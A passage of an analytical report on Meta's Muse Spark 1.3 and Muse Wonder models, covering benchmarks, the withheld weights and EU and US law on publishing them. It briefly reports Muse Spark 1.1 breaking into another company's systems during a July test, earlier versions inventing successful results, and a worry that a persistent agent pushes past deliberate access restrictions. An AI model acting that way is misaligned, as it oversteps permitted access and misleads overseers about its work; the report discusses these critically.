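| AutomationBench, business workflows | 49.6 | 38.2 | 46.7 | 50.3 |
| Meta's internal test of following instructions | 57.8 | 46.2 | 60.5 | 59.1 |
| MRCR, recall from 512,000 to 1 million tokens | 98.1 | 55.5 | 73.8 | Not given |
| DeepSWE v1.1, long programming jobs | 75.4 | 55.0 | 73.0 | 74.0 |
| SWEAtlas, understanding a codebase | 59.4 | 46.2 | 53.5 | 52.7 |
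| Terminal-Bench 2.1, coding in a terminal | 88.8 | 82.9 | 88.8 | 86.7 |

The biggest gain was in MRCR, a test in which the model must repeat its answer to a particular one of several very similar requests in a long conversation. Version 1.2 could accept a million tokens but often lost track of what was in them. An agent that works for hours builds up that much text, so better recall probably explains some of the improvement on long jobs.

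Wang told Bloomberg that Muse Spark 1.3 was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at coding. In Meta's figures, it was ahead on two of the three coding tests and level on the third. He also called it competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which Meta left out of the comparison. Muse Spark 1.3 beat Opus 5 on all three coding tests but was slightly behind it on most of the others. It failed to complete two out of three OSWorld tasks, as did GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.

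Wang said the model used about 25 percent fewer tokens than 1.2 for the same tasks. Meta kept its prices unchanged, so a job that cost $21 with version 1.2 would cost about $15.75 if input and output both shrank by a quarter. A company hosting the weights would also save, because each job would need less computing time. Wang's figure is an average, and the launch coverage included no breakdown. A developer who chose the max setting would lose some of the saving.

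Meta had trained 1.2 together with Muse Code, but it trained 1.3 across a varied set of harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and pass it the results. This makes 1.3 more useful to developers who prefer another company's coding tool. It would also make the weights more valuable to outsiders, since a downloaded copy would depend less on Meta's own software.

### Confirmation before irreversible actions

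Meta trained the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, seek help when it is stuck and confirm before doing anything consequential. Meta says the model is also better at reporting obstacles, where an earlier version might have invented a successful result. According to SiliconANGLE, Wang said the model would ask for confirmation before every irreversible action.

"Every time" is a strong claim for behaviour a model learns in training. The model scored 57.8 percent on Meta's own test of following instructions. That test covers much more than asking permission, so the model may be far more dependable about asking for confirmation. Still, a developer would be unwise to let it delete customer records without another check.

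The habit of asking first mainly protects people from accidents. If an agent is about to erase the wrong folder, its user has a chance to stop it. But a criminal who wants the agent to erase someone else's files will say yes. Anyone who had the weights could also train the habit out.

鲍 reports that Wang said Meta had applied lessons from the July testing incident, in which Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems, to its safety work on 1.3. He told Axios that Meta, unlike other leading labs, had "not yet had to pause" any work over safety, but had put more money into safety and alignment. He also called safety one of the company's most important subjects because it had stronger models in development.

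### The risk ratings and the max setting

Wang said Meta had tested the model thoroughly and given it safety training before deciding to release it. None of the launch reports includes the risk levels Meta assigned to 1.3. Under its scaling framework, though, Meta must have judged the risk of 1.3 as a hosted model to be moderate or lower after safeguards, at least at the settings it released.

Version 1.3's ratings before safeguards were probably no better than those Meta gave version 1.1 in July, when biology and cybersecurity were the main concerns. Version 1.3 is more capable, and its main improvement is that it can follow a plan for longer and correct its mistakes. That ought to help with hacking tasks that require a chain of steps across several machines, all of which the first Muse Spark failed in April. This is an inference from the general benchmarks, and the hacking results for 1.3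 could turn out to be less worrying.

Meta released the lower reasoning settings on 2 September and said the max setting would follow "shortly after we finish additional safety testing". Testing max separately made sense because a model with more time to reason can solve problems it would otherwise fail, including dangerous ones, even with the same weights. Meta had already written a separate report in June on the contemplating mode of the first Muse Spark.

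Meta could not have held back the max setting if it had published the weights. It controls how long the model may reason on its own servers, but anyone with a copy of the weights can let it reason for as long as their hardware allows. Publishing 1.3 on 2 September would have given the public a form of the model that Meta considered too little tested for paying customers. That was a solid safety reason to keep the weights private that day, whatever else Meta was considering, but it would have lasted only until Meta finished the tests.

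### What a lead of one point meant

Artificial Analysis scored the new model at 61 on its Intelligence Index at the xhigh setting and 62 at max. SiliconANGLE reported the higher figure on launch day and noted that only Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 had scored higher. Customers could not yet use the max setting, so Artificial Analysis presumably had early access.

These were the relevant scores for open weights that week. The Chinese companies Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba make Kimi, GLM and Qwen, respectively.

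| Model | Intelligence Index | Weights on 2 September |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 62 | Undecided |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (xhigh) | 61 | Undecided |
| Kimi K3 | 60 | Published |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | Published |
| Qwen3.8 | 58 | Published |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 57 | Promised |

Opening 1.3 would have given Meta the highest-scoring open-weight model in the world. Opening 1.2 would put it fourth, behind three Chinese models. Zuckerberg had written in August that American open models should be the best anywhere, and 1.3 was the only Muse model that could have put an American open model first on the index.

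But first place would have rested on a small lead. At the xhigh reasoning setting, Muse Spark 1.3 scored one point above Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Moving it from xhigh to max also raised its score by one point, with the same weights. Kimi might have drawn level if Moonshot had given it a longer reasoning setting.

Chance also affects index scores. Suppose an index averages ten benchmarks with 200 questions each, and a model answers 60 percent of them correctly. Replacing the questions with others of the same kind would typically move the average by about 1.1 points, and the difference between two such models by about 1.5. The real uncertainty depends on how many questions Artificial Analysis uses and how often it repeats them. It is smaller when the models answer the same questions, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. Still, a one-point lead does not establish that one model is better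 than another.

The lead could also come from a single benchmark. With ten equally weighted benchmarks, a model that scores ten points higher on one and the same on the rest gets one extra point overall.

A published version of 1.3 might not have kept its lead. Meta gave the open version of 1.2 extra safety training and would presumably have done the same for 1.3, with some effect on the scores. Many people would also have compressed the weights to fit their machines. When Meta compressed Glimmer for smaller computers, the results got 1.0 percent worse, which is about the size of 1.3's lead.

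Wang said that 1.3 "outperforms any of the current Chinese models", and it did score slightly higher than them on the index. According to 鲍, he also acknowledged that OpenAI was about to release a more advanced model called Astra. Google and Anthropic had both announced new models that week. At this pace, Meta could have expected to hold first place among open-weight models for only weeks.

The gap between Meta's two models matters more in practice than the ranking, which was mostly a matter of prestige. Version 1.3 scored four or five points higher than 1.2 on the index, and Meta's benchmarks show gains of more than ten points on most of the tests in the comparison above. A developer who got the 1.2 weights would have a noticeably weaker model than Meta's paying customers, especially for long jobs.

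### Possible reasons for the delay

Neither Wang nor Zuckerberg explained the wait, so any explanation is an inference. Four are plausible, and more than one may be true.

Meta had not finished testing the max setting, and publishing the weights would have released it too. An open release would also have required the framework's retraining tests. In early September, Meta had not yet released the weights for 1.2, and the extra safety training it announced for that model in October suggests that some of this work was still going on. It would have made sense for the team to finish with 1.2 before starting on 1.3.

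But Meta readily gave this explanation for the max setting. If tests were also the only obstacle to publishing the weights, Wang could have told Bloomberg so, and it would have made Meta look responsible. Testing also explains a delay better than it explains indecision, because a company that intends to publish once a model passes its tests has made a decision, even if it doesn't know the date.

**API revenue.** SiliconANGLE wrote that Meta had abandoned the open approach of Llama because investors were nervous about when its spending would pay off. 鲍 likewise described balancing openness against the expected return on a huge investment as Meta's central problem. Both are the writers' judgements, and neither quotes Wang as saying that Meta held back the 1.3 weights to protect sales. But Meta had a commercial reason to do so. On 2 September version 1.3 became the best model it had to sell,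 and if it had released the weights, other companies would have started selling the model too.

Wang said some developers were using "trillions of tokens per week", but that usage could bring in very little revenue for Meta to protect. A trillion fresh input tokens cost $1.25 million at the standard price, while a trillion input tokens that Meta has already processed and stored cost $2,000 at the contributor price. Without knowing the mix of token types and prices, nobody outside Meta can estimate revenue from Wang's remark.

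Revenue helps explain why Meta would treat the two versions differently. Once it was selling 1.3 at the same price as 1.2, few customers had a reason to keep paying for 1.2, so Meta would lose little revenue by giving 1.2 away. But it had no better model to offer customers of 1.3. According to 鲍, Meta was also preparing a cloud business that would sell computing power and access to models. Such a business might eventually reduce the revenue lost by releasing weights, because Meta could earn money by hosting a model it also gave away.

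**Waiting for Watermelon.** If Meta prefers to open a model only after it has something stronger to sell, it would have wanted to wait for Watermelon before releasing the 1.3 weights. SiliconANGLE made a similar guess about version 1.2, suggesting that Meta might release its weights by the time Watermelon arrived. Meta launched Watermelon as Muse Wonder on 12 October. *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) described the launch as a major milestone for the company. SiliconANGLE's guess was nearly right, as the open version of 1.2 followed three days after the launch.

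The timing could be a coincidence, since safety work on 1.2 might have ended that week anyway. The explanation has a bigger problem with 1.3, because Meta still did not release the weights after Muse Wonder gave it a stronger product to sell. Waiting for Watermelon could explain the delay in September and early October, but something else must have kept the weights private afterwards.

Releasing the weights could also help Meta's rivals. In August Zuckerberg called even a two-month lead extremely valuable, and a year earlier he worried about releases that mainly helped competitors. A rival with the weights could distil the model more efficiently than one with API access, because it could see the probability the model gave to every possible next token. An API normally returns only the generated text, which contains much less information for training another model.

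Wang believed that 1.3 was ahead of every Chinese model, so Chinese developers were among those who could have gained from the release of its weights. But a lead of one or two index points suggests they would not have gained much in general ability. They might have learned more from particular strengths, such as the model's recall over very long texts. There is no record of Wang or Zuckerberg applying this argument to 1.3, and it is the most speculative of the four.

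EU law may also have been a factor. The Next Web pointed out that publishing the weights would not exempt Meta from the heavier duties that apply to the most capable models. That removes one possible reason to publish them, but it gives Meta no reason to delay.

The max tests and the commercial value of a new flagship model are together enough to explain why Meta made no promise on 2 September. The tests can explain the first few weeks of the delay. The longer Meta keeps the weights private, the more likely it is that it has commercial reasons or has found a safety problem that more training cannot fix.

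### The 1.3 weights since September

As of early December 2026, there is no known announcement or news report of a decision on the 1.3 weights. Meta has probably left the question open. It could also have decided privately against publishing them, and it would have had little reason to announce that because it never promised to release them.

Meta could have settled the matter on 15 October, when it released Muse Spark Open, but it did not mention version 1.3 in the announcement. The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) reported Meta's claim that the new model matched and in some cases beat the leading Chinese ones. Wang called Muse Spark Open the most capable "US" open-weight model, a narrower claim than Meta might have made for 1.3 in September.

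Meta also wrote that it wanted "everyone to have access to the best models", but it had not released the weights of at least two better models, Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder.

Unfinished tests have become a less likely explanation for the delay as time has passed. Meta released the open version of 1.2 71 days after the original release. At the same pace, an open version of 1.3 would have appeared around 12 November. It might reasonably have taken longer, because a more capable model needs stronger safeguards, but the team could also have reused much of what it had learned from 1.2.

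Publishing 1.3 would now reveal less than it would have in September, because rivals can already study the base model it shares with Muse Spark Open. They still lack the later training that made 1.3 better at long jobs. PyTorch announced support for training the open model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, so a well-funded laboratory could try to reproduce those gains. That would take much more work than downloading the 1.3 weights, because the laboratory would have to build its own practice tasks and pay for the computing time.

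The commercial cost of releasing the 1.3 weights should also fall as customers move to Muse Wonder. The safety problem will not get easier, because an old model can help with an attack as well as it could when it was new. Meta would still need safeguards for 1.3 that survive retraining.

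## What EU and US law asks of a company that publishes a frontier model's weights

No known EU or US law forbids a company to publish the weights of a model like Muse Spark 1.3. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, exempts open-source models from some paperwork. But The Next Web pointed out in September that the exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", a class meant for the most capable ones. The US has fewer rules on published weights, and most of them come from California.

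### What the AI Act requires of every provider

The Act has rules for general-purpose models, meaning those that can do many different tasks. As a guide, the European Commission (2025) counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train. Training a model with one billion parameters typically takes about that many, and Meta's models are much larger.

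The company that puts such a model on the EU market is its provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, Article 53 requires the provider to keep technical documentation for the authorities, covering how it trained and tested the model and how much computing power and energy it used. The provider must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of what it trained the model on. Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there.

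These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone its rules on high-risk uses such as hiring and law enforcement. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists no change that affects the duties on general-purpose models.

Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark gives little detail. It mentions public posts from Facebook and Instagram, licensed data, users' conversations with the model and material generated by other AI models. Where the official form calls for the most relevant websites Meta had crawled, Meta refers readers to a general page about its crawlers. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which grades these summaries, gave Meta's a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, about the same grades as most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's summaries.

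### Which licences count as open source

A provider doesn't have to prepare the two sets of documentation or appoint a representative if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence, publishes the weights, and explains the model's architecture and use. It still needs a copyright policy and a training summary, because the weights don't show what the model was trained on.

Under the Commission's guidelines, such a licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. A licence does not qualify if it allows only non-commercial use, requires a separate licence for certain commercial uses, or limits the number of users. The developer may restrict dangerous uses, but only in proportion to the risk and without unfairly targeting particular groups.

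The guidelines treat a licence as a way of making money if it requires payment for commercial use or for "use over a certain scale". They do not mention revenue limits, but a licence that charges only companies above a revenue limit would almost certainly fail.

Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence meets the conditions for the exemption. The Llama licences do not, because of their 700-million-user limit, and neither does Muse Spark Open's licence if, as its terms imply, some commercial users must pay. Meta could sell API access to a model with an Apache licence and keep the exemption, because the Commission allows optional paid services alongside a free download.

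Under the guidelines, a developer can also avoid being the provider by clearly excluding its model from the EU market, including as part of other companies' products. Llama 4's terms probably did not meet this condition, because they let an American company sell a Llama product to European customers.

### The line at 10^25 operations

The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. Training is usually estimated to take six operations per weight for each training token. About two of these are for processing the token (a multiplication and an addition), and about four are for working out how to adjust the weight.

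The Commission gives this formula for dense models and uses the total number of parameters. For a mixture-of-experts model, the number of active parameters gives a better estimate. Muse Spark Open has 42 billion, so the calculation is:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 42 billion) ≈ 40 trillion tokens

Using all 816 billion parameters instead would make the model appear to cross the threshold at about 2 trillion tokens, but most of the operations counted would never have taken place.

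There is no known public figure for how much computation Meta used to train Muse Spark. In July, *Meta Sparks A Price War* listed version 1.1's parameter count and training data as undisclosed. In April, Meta compared Muse Spark's efficiency with Llama 4 Maverick's but gave no total for Muse Spark's training computation.

A rough guess at the training compute is possible from Meta's training summary, which reports more than 10 trillion tokens each for text, for images and video, and for audio. If these data sets don't overlap and the model processed each one once with 42 billion active parameters, training took at least 7.6 × 10^24 operations, about three quarters of the threshold. But Meta describes the three data sets in the same words, so they may overlap. Meta could also have used some data several times, and the first Muse Spark may have been a different size from the open version.

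Besides this first stage of training, providers must include in the official count post-training and the computation used to generate private synthetic data, even data they discard. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. The count excludes tests and the training of a larger model from which the developer distilled this one. Glimmer can therefore be distilled from Muse Spark without Muse Spark's training computation counting toward its total. With 30 billion parameters, Glimmer would need to train on about 56 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

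Muse Spark is probably close to or above the EU's training-compute threshold. If it is above, Meta had to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model would cross the threshold, and give an estimate of its training compute to two significant figures. The Commission keeps confidential business information secret, so it may have an estimate that the public has not seen.

A provider can try to prove that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones and so doesn't belong in the class. Meta would find that difficult for Muse Spark 1.3, which Wang described as competitive with Claude Fable 5.1. The Commission can also put a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations in the class if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The threshold could change. The Commission's priorities for 2026 included reviewing it, according to LexisNexis' *EU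 Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but there is no known decision to raise or lower it.

### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of these models. A provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and assess and reduce systemic risks to the EU. It must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must protect the model and the computers it runs on from theft and misuse.

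| Duty | Open-source licence, no systemic risk | Other licence or closed, no systemic risk | Systemic risk, any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, for providers based elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy and training summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
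| Notification and the four Article 55 duties | No | No | Yes |

Several of these duties are harder to carry out once the weights are public. Meta would learn about a serious incident involving a downloaded copy only if somebody told it. Providers must keep reducing risks while the model is in use, but Meta cannot add safeguards to other people's copies.

The Commission treats everything a provider does with a model after the start of its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Spark Open share a base model, so they probably count as the same model. Meta's training summary supports this reading, since it covers "Muse Spark" without a version number and includes data collected up to June, two months after the first release. If 1.3 has systemic risk, Meta could not avoid the extra duties by arguing that the open version is weaker.

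Outsiders who alter the model take on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third as much computation as the original training took. If they cannot find out or estimate that amount, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations. Someone who retrained Muse Spark Open on a billion tokens would use about 2.5 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/13,000 of that limit. A person can therefore remove a model's safety training without taking on a provider's duties, though other laws still apply to what they do with the model.

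### Meta's refusal to sign the code of practice

The Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice that providers can follow to meet these duties. Meta refused to sign it in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the code introduced legal uncertainties and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as ITPro reported. Google and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta confirmed in its 2026 training summary that it still had not signed.

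In July 2026 Meta signed a code on labelling AI-generated content, which is separate from the code it had refused to sign (PPC Land, 2026). The labelling code does not cover the risks of publishing weights.

Meta did not sign the general-purpose code. It has the same legal duties as the companies that did, but must show by other means that it meets them. The Commission expects non-signatories to explain, for example, how their measures differ from the code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. They also give up a possible reason for a lower fine.

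The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, three days before Meta released Muse Spark 1.2. It can demand information, test a model, and order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Meta, 3 percent would be about $7.8 billion if its revenue in every quarter matched that of the third quarter of 2026.

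The Commission is unlikely to start with such a fine. The AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, including extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). More than 30 companies received one, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). There is no public confirmation that Meta was among them.

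### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and has stricter rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million, which Meta easily exceeds. A model with 42 billion active parameters would need about 400 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, so Muse Spark Open is probably too small for the law to cover, though a larger model such as Watermelon might be covered.

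A large developer must publish and follow rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and any work by outside evaluators. It must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must also protect employees who report serious dangers.

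California's SB 53 has no exemption for open weights, and it counts letting others modify or copy a model as deploying it. The law may affect publication most by requiring companies to follow their own rules. Meta's scaling framework says the company must restrict access to the weights of a model with a high risk rating. If SB 53 covers the model, California's attorney general could sue Meta for ignoring that rule. Meta could change the rule first, but it would have to publish and justify the change within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Meta takes in that much revenue about every two minutes, so bad publicity would probably concern it more.

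### Federal rules and testing

No known federal law requires a developer to test a model or get permission before publishing its weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule did not cover published weights, and the department announced that May that it would withdraw it. Ordinary export controls also generally exclude technology and software that anyone can obtain.

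The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models, but developers choose whether to give it early access. It can test published weights without the developer's agreement, as it did with DeepSeek's models in 2025, but by then the weights are available to everyone else too. The commitments that Zuckerberg and other executives made at the White House in September 2026 are also voluntary.

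In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 will remain in force unless a court or Congress overrides it.

### How the law affects the choice to publish

EU law gives Meta a modest reason to publish the weights of a small model like Glimmer under a standard open-source licence, because Meta would have fewer documents to prepare. It would lose that benefit under a licence that charges large commercial users, but the extra paperwork would probably cost little compared with the revenue that licence could protect.

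Meta has the same formal duties for a model with systemic risk whether or not it publishes the weights. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover even models a company never releases to the public. But once the weights are public, Meta has fewer ways to meet those duties, and a withdrawal order would not remove the copies people had already downloaded. The law therefore gives Meta a reason to finish its safety work before publishing, and some reason not to publish at all if it doubts that the safeguards will last.

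That could have made Meta more cautious about Muse Spark 1.3, especially because the first requests for information went out nine days before the launch. No available source says it did. The Next Web called the decision a compliance matter in Europe but did not report that the law had delayed it. The same rules were in force when Meta published Muse Spark Open in October, so they did not stop it from releasing a large model.

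## Watermelon, released in October 2026 as Muse Wonder

In July 2026 Wang told Meta's staff about a larger model, internally named Watermelon. He said it had used about ten times as much computation as Avocado, the model Meta had released in April as the first Muse Spark, and that it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on benchmarks. On 2 September he called it "extremely competitive" but gave no release date, and Zuckerberg included a watermelon emoji in his post about coming releases. On 12 October Meta released Watermelon as Muse Wonder, along with a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full.

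Meta's press release, *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*, uses only the new name. But Muse Wonder fits what Wang and Zuckerberg had said about Watermelon, because it is larger than Muse Spark and was the next new model Meta launched after their September remarks. The code name could refer to either version or both, so it is unclear which one Wang's tenfold figure applies to.

### What ten times the computation buys

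Developers usually use extra training computation for both a bigger model and more text. The computation needed is roughly proportional to the number of active weights multiplied by the number of training tokens. If Meta used ten times as much computation and increased both numbers by the same factor, each would be about 3.2 times as large. If the first Muse Spark had 42 billion active weights, as Muse Spark Open does, Muse Wonder would have about 130 billion and would need about three times as much computation to produce each token.

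Meta may have divided the budget differently. It credits the improvement to both pretraining, the first stage of training, and reinforcement learning, which can use a lot of computation without making the model bigger. Still, *What Muse Wonder and frontier AI means for Meta* (Nusca, 2026) describes the new models as bigger, smarter and slower than Muse Spark, as one would expect if much of the budget went into size.

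The size affects who could use the weights if Meta published them. If the total number of weights also grew by a factor of 3.2, from Muse Spark Open's 816 billion to about 2.6 trillion, they would fill 2,600 gigabytes at one byte each. Meta ran Muse Spark Open on two Mac Studio computers, but a model of this size would need at least six. Zuckerberg's 2025 worry about sharing models too big for most others to run may therefore apply to Muse Wonder, though it hardly applied to the first Muse Spark.

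A tenfold increase over the rough estimate for Muse Spark would put Muse Wonder at 7.6 × 10^25 operations, well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about three quarters of California's threshold of 10^26. The estimate is too rough to show whether California's law covers Muse Wonder, but Meta would have a hard time arguing that the model falls below the EU's threshold.

Meta trained both versions at Prometheus, a data centre in Ohio that it describes as gigawatt-scale. A gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, could power roughly 700,000 processors like Nvidia's H100, including their cooling. At 40 percent of their top speed, those processors would perform 10^26 operations in about four days. Prometheus was therefore large enough to take Muse Wonder past any of the legal thresholds, but its size does not show how much of it Meta used or for how long.

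On launch day, Zuckerberg discussed the cost with Wang and the interviewer John Collison on the podcast Cheeky Pint. He recalled that at the end of 2025 Meta was about to commit $100 billion or $200 billion before anyone had seen the models, and he had asked Wang, "are you sure this is going to work?" Most of that money buys data centres and processors, which Meta can use for other things, so it is not the cost of one model.

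### Active Memory and Active Focus

Meta built Muse Wonder mainly for agents, including personal agents that might handle an insurance claim and professional agents that might write software. Meta promotes two of its abilities, Active Memory and Active Focus. With Active Memory, the model remembers important facts about a user across conversations and finds the relevant ones when a task needs them. With Active Focus, it keeps working toward a difficult goal by trying other approaches and recovering from errors. It also asks for clarification and checks with the user before important actions.

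Using a model does not change its weights, so anything it needs to remember between sessions has to be stored outside it and put back into its input. Training can teach the model what to save, when to look for it and how to use it. Someone who downloaded the weights would get these skills but would have to build the storage, which they could keep on their own computer. AsiaOne's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) mentions privacy concerns in connection with Muse, the personal agent that Muse Wonder will soon help to power. Meta says such an agent often works across a person's messages, calendars and documents. Because the weights are closed, anyone who wants Muse Wonder to do this has to let Meta's servers process that data.

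Active Focus can be a safety problem as well as a convenience. Meta writes that the model keeps "working through blockers". Some blockers are bugs or missing files, but others are deliberate access restrictions. Muse Spark 1.1 had already got into another company's systems during the July test. A more persistent model needs to be better at telling the two apart, and the promised check before important actions helps only if the model recognises that an action is important.

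### Who can use it

Developers can use Muse Wonder through the Meta Model API and Muse Code. Muse Wonder Full is available only in Muse Code, and only on the Power and Maximum plans, according to The Rundown's guide *How to Use Meta's New AI for Work*. In the Muse app, Meta planned to offer Muse Wonder to subscribers first.

Developers therefore can't build their own products on Muse Wonder Full, even if they are willing to pay by the token. If the model is expensive to run, Meta may not have enough computing capacity to sell it more widely. Meta's strongest model is harder to get than Muse Spark 1.3 was, since developers could call that model through the API on the day of its release.

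### Results in Meta's tests and others

Meta reports leading results for Muse Wonder on benchmarks for agents, memory and coding. Its tests include Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, which requires a model to produce legal documents from source material while following detailed instructions, and SWE-Marathon, which measures work on long software projects. Meta compared the model with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. According to Nusca, Meta claims its models "can hang with" these rivals. *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) incorrectly states that Meta had published no benchmarks for Muse Wonder.

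Two models can get similar scores on popular benchmarks even though one copes much better with unfamiliar work. To measure this difference, Meta combined results into two scores, one for the kinds of task it had concentrated on in post-training and one for tasks it had not targeted. It ran Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full at several levels of reasoning effort and plotted the two scores against each other. More reasoning improved both models' scores on unfamiliar tasks at about the same rate. But Muse Wonder Full scored higher on those tasks than its score on familiar tasks would predict, based on Muse Spark 1.3's results.

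If that is right, ordinary benchmarks understate how much capability Meta withholds when it publishes a smaller model. Someone choosing between a downloaded Muse Spark and a hosted Muse Wonder might see a small difference on benchmarks but a larger one in their own work. However, Meta chose which tasks counted as unfamiliar, and some of them may still resemble the training tasks. The comparison also used Muse Wonder Full, so the version available to developers through the API may have less of this advantage.

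Outside tests also put the model close to the best. The headline of *刚刚，Meta最强旗舰多项屠榜！智能水平仅落后Opus 5.5两分* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, puts Meta's new flagship two points behind Claude Opus 5.5 in intelligence, presumably on the Intelligence Index. That gap is too small to mean much.

The Rundown ran a much smaller test. It gave the standard version a workshop brief and asked for an agenda and a budget, then changed the number of attendees, and finally changed the requirements so that the plan became impossible. A good answer to the last step would explain the conflict and ask what could change. Muse Wonder passed all three steps. This is weak evidence that the model asks when it should, because it comes from a single conversation in which the model used no tools and so could not do any damage.

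### How Wang's claims held up

Wang's comparison with GPT-5.5 was a modest claim even in July, because OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6. By September the smaller Muse Spark 1.3 matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol on all three coding tests Meta published. If Watermelon had only matched GPT-5.5 at launch, Meta would have had little reason to release it. Wang was probably describing an unfinished model, and Meta improved it a lot over the next three months.

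The October results support the description "extremely competitive," though it was vague enough to be hard to disprove. Wang had also said in September that the model was on schedule, and Meta released it within six weeks. Investors seem to have been pleased, since Meta's shares rose about 4 percent on the afternoon of the launch, according to AsiaOne.

Wang's figure of ten times the computation remains unconfirmed. The press release gives no training total for either Muse Spark or Muse Wonder. A slower model trained in a gigawatt-scale data centre is consistent with that figure, but equally consistent with five or twenty times the computation.

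### Safety at launch

Meta says it trained the Muse Wonder models to share private information only with the user's permission, to refuse to help with harmful acts, and to help people defend against cyberattacks. It wanted developers and security teams to be able to look for flaws in their own code, so it did not train the models to refuse all such work.

An attacker needs the same skill as those security teams, and the model often can't identify the code's owner. When the model runs on Meta's servers, Meta can consider other evidence, such as who the customer is and what else the account has asked for. If Meta published the weights, it would have to choose one level of caution in advance for everyone. A strict model would frustrate defenders, and attackers could still retrain it to remove the caution.

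Meta said it had released the models in line with its scaling framework and promised a full report with more safety evaluations "soon". Its press release gave no risk ratings, but the framework implies that Meta judged the remaining risk of the hosted models to be moderate or lower. The biological rating before safeguards was presumably still high, as it had been for weaker Muse models, unless Meta found a way to remove the relevant knowledge.

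The safety report for the first Muse Spark also came out after the model's release, 20 days later. A delay like that matters less for a hosted model than for a downloadable one, because Meta can still restrict a hosted model if outside experts find a serious mistake in the report.

### Why the weights are closed

When Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October, Wang said that "because of both safety and capabilities" the company would "generally not open-source our most powerful models", as Constantin reported from Bloomberg's coverage. The Chinese business outlet Yicai also reported his next sentence, that it was important to keep opening good models over time and that Meta intended to do so.

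The statement is more definite than anything Zuckerberg wrote in 2025 or August 2026. Wang described a general policy, and the word "generally" leaves room for exceptions.

Wang's second reason, "capabilities", is unclear. He more likely meant that Meta does not want to hand a very capable model to its competitors than that the model has dangerous abilities, which "safety" would largely cover. Some of the trade press gave the two reasons as security and performance, which also suggests a commercial meaning, but that wording could equally be a loose paraphrase. Wang did not elaborate in the quoted remarks.

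In 2024 Zuckerberg expected it would be harder to give a model away once the model became part of the product, as it now has. On Cheeky Pint, he said Meta trains its models from start to finish to be good personal agents, and the episode's published topic list includes "Why the model is the product". A rival building its own agent from the Muse Wonder weights would start with a model made for that job.

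Nusca reports that advertising brings in more than 98 percent of Meta's $201 billion in annual revenue. He also cites Deutsche Bank analyst Benjamin Black, who thought the Muse agent could account for up to 8 percent of revenue by 2030, or about $36 billion. That figure relies on the optimistic assumption that Meta's total revenue will more than double, to around $450 billion.

Constantin contrasts Wang's policy with Zuckerberg's September remark about labs that hold back advanced models. But Zuckerberg was asking for wide access, which Meta provides for Muse Wonder through the API. Meta offers Muse Wonder Full only to some subscribers of one coding tool.

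Constantin also suggests that the EU's AI Act rewards Meta's division between open and closed models. The Act is unlikely to explain the decision, because Muse Spark Open's licence probably does not qualify for the Act's open-source exemption, and Muse Wonder probably has the full set of duties either way.

### When Meta might publish Muse Wonder

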